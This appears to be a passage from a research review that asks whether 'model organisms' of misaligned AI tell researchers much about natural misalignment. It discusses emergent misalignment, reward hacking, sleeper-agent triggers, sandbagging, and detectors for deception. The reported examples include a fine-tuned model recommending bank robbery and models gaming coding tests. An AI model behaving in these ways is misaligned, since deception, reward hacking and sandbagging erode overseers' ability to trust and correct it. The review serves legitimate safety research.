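Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement. Minder and colleagues didn't hold trait strength constant. In one small Llama model, a little mixing reduced the traces to normal levels but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. That belief weakened much less in their other models. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the trait equally strong, which may have restored some of the traces. They also discovered afterwards that one of their sources of ordinary data contained many duplicates, so the mixture was less varied than they had intended. The two studies also used different tools,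 and the logit lens, which is closer to the earlier study's methods, tended to find less in mixed organisms.

*How to train your model organism* advises against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so. It describes organisms made from Llama 3.1 8B that had learned biases in medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. In all six comparisons, mixing made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one set of chat data, 11.1% of the answers used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. But these organisms had almost no readable traces in their activations even without mixing, so they could show this drawback but not whether mixing reduces such traces.

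### Organisms with collateral damage

Installing a trait can damage a model in ways unrelated to the trait. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, tested published organisms on general abilities. Most kept their scores on a standard knowledge test but became worse at following instructions and at predicting web text. Almost all also became much less consistent in their preferences between outcomes.

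Some model organisms repeated their training data unprompted. In 18,584 completions from document-trained AuditBench organisms based on Qwen, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. For example, one organism, when asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise. Of 300 sampled leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as documented fact. A naturally acquired trait wouldn't come with documents describing it, so a tool that relies on such leaks would probably do much worse at detecting one.

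Readers of the note disputed how bad the damage was. One of AuditBench's developers pointed out that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen organisms without reasoning, which would explain why one of them often failed to reason properly afterwards, and added that the benchmark's main results came from the Llama versions. Another reader argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions less well. But this reader agreed that the traits were too conspicuous for organisms meant to test auditing methods.

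Damage can also make an organism's trait harder to find. *How to train your model organism* retrains 80 organisms from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which each model follows a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. Retraining with DPO restored much of the ability and natural reasoning that the organisms had lost in their original fine-tuning. The logit lens's results improved most on the organisms whose abilities recovered most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, those with better general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens (a rank correlation of 0.76). Results for the medical organisms were mixed. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

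This weakens a common defence of simple organisms. *Pando* argues that negative results are informative because a tool that struggles in a simplified setting is unlikely to solve the harder real problem. That holds only if the simplified setting is easier for the tool. If fine-tuning has damaged the representations that the tool reads, the tool could fail on the organism and still work on an undamaged model. The correlations don't establish that damage causes the failures, but they are a reason to check for it before dismissing a tool.

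One way to reduce the damage is to average the organism's weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(organism)

*How to train your model organism* reports that one organism's age bias remained about as strong at q = 0.8, while its medical accuracy and the naturalness of its written reasoning moved back towards those of the original model. The bias fell below the required level only at q = 0.6 or lower. DPO also preserved more medical knowledge than training directly on the biased answers. These changes make an organism behave more like a normal model, but they don't show that its trait works the way a naturally acquired one would.

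A model organism can also be uninformative because its behaviour is too simple. A 2025 project built a small collection of models that misbehaved more when told that nobody was monitoring them, then tested two detectors on eight cases. The detectors did well on some cases and little better than chance on others. The organiser thought the models were too toy-like for the results to apply even to current advanced systems, but still favoured building larger and more varied collections.

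### A direction that existed before the organism

Work on emergent misalignment makes a stronger case for model organisms. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When the model was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

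To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model underlying GPT-4o, before this fine-tuning. One of its features became much more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In ordinary text, the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so they called it a "misaligned persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, though some were also incoherent. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations nearly eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and reduced it less in one trained on bad legal information.

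This finding transfers in a limited but useful sense. The feature exists in a model that nobody had trained to misbehave, and it can cause misbehaviour there. In the version of GPT-4o used for ChatGPT, the feature is most active on prompts that try to get around the model's rules by asking it to adopt an unusual persona. By studying the organism, researchers therefore found a representation that also matters in ordinary use. Misalignment acquired in ordinary training might still work through something else.

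OpenAI also produced broad misalignment in o3-mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers instead of giving it answers to copy. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". The result is evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one training method, but OpenAI deliberately rewarded wrong answers, so o3-mini was still a model organism.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared three published model organisms trained independently on different kinds of bad data. Training shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. This suggests that the mechanism isn't specific to one dataset. But all three came from narrow fine-tuning, so the shared direction could still reflect that method.

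Other work has found emergent misalignment less robust. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models into and out of misalignment. Some internal changes that earlier research had treated as signatures of misalignment didn't consistently track the models' behaviour. Rapid recovery also largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length in the training data. These results make it riskier to assume that the persona mechanism operates in other models, though they don't refute the persona feature itself, which OpenAI tested by intervening on it directly.

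### Misalignment as a by-product

A more natural model organism would acquire its bad behaviour as a side effect of training for something else. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in 2025. Models that learned to pass coding tests without solving the problem (reward hacking) in Anthropic's own training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

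Researchers told the models about the available hacks, either in a prompt or through synthetic documents, and then rewarded the models for passing the tests. Most models learned to hack, but the resulting misalignment was inconsistent. After document training and reinforcement learning, one run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model acted badly in 65% of trials of a scenario about framing a colleague, but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of direct questions about its values and goals. In a second run with a different seed, the rates were 39% and 7.5%.

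The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their models. Part of the apparent side effect may therefore have come from how the researchers introduced the hacks.

Golechha and colleagues argue that if an organism's training roughly matches how the trait could plausibly arise in the target, the two models' representations should roughly match too. Szablewski and colleagues' study gives this some support, because it shows that the same behaviour can leave different internal traces depending on the training method. But the argument assumes that small departures from the natural path won't matter much, and the failure to reproduce a consistent effect with a similar procedure on different models casts some doubt on that.

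### Do detectors work outside the organisms?

A detector could work on natural cases even if model organisms are unrealistic, as long as it detects something the two share. Anthropic tested simple probes on the sleeper agents, which write insecure code when a prompt contains a trigger. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs of text, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probes predicted misbehaviour well across several base models, triggers and training methods. They worked because the signal of upcoming misbehaviour was unusually prominent in the model's activations. The researchers left open whether naturally arising deception would be as prominent.

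The evidence in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* is more encouraging. The researchers trained probes on simple examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Nobody had fine-tuned Llama to deceive, so the result shows that a detector built on artificial examples can work on behaviour that researchers didn't install. But the researchers designed the situations to elicit deception, and they considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

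*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found much less transfer. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples, mostly by pressuring open models to contradict answers they had given in neutral conditions, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning it.

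The detectors transferred best between similar situations. For example, training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped detect cases where it pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The models hadn't been trained to lie, so using more natural examples isn't enough to make detectors transfer. The labels were also uncertain. A second check changed about a quarter of them, and some failures may reflect confusion about what counts as a lie.

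A detector can also learn to recognise the organism instead of the trait. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested detectors for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed responses from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest responses came from the same model, because they had learned to tell the models apart. A comparison between a deceptive organism and an honest original model could go wrong in the same way, since fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as the trait under study.

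None of these studies trained a detector on organisms and then tested it on a trait acquired in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether interpretability tools that help with implanted behaviours also help with natural ones. Auditors can miss natural cases. Anthropic has reported that its pre-release audits gave no warning of severe misalignment it later found in its production models, but this was a general auditing failure, not a test of detectors developed on organisms.
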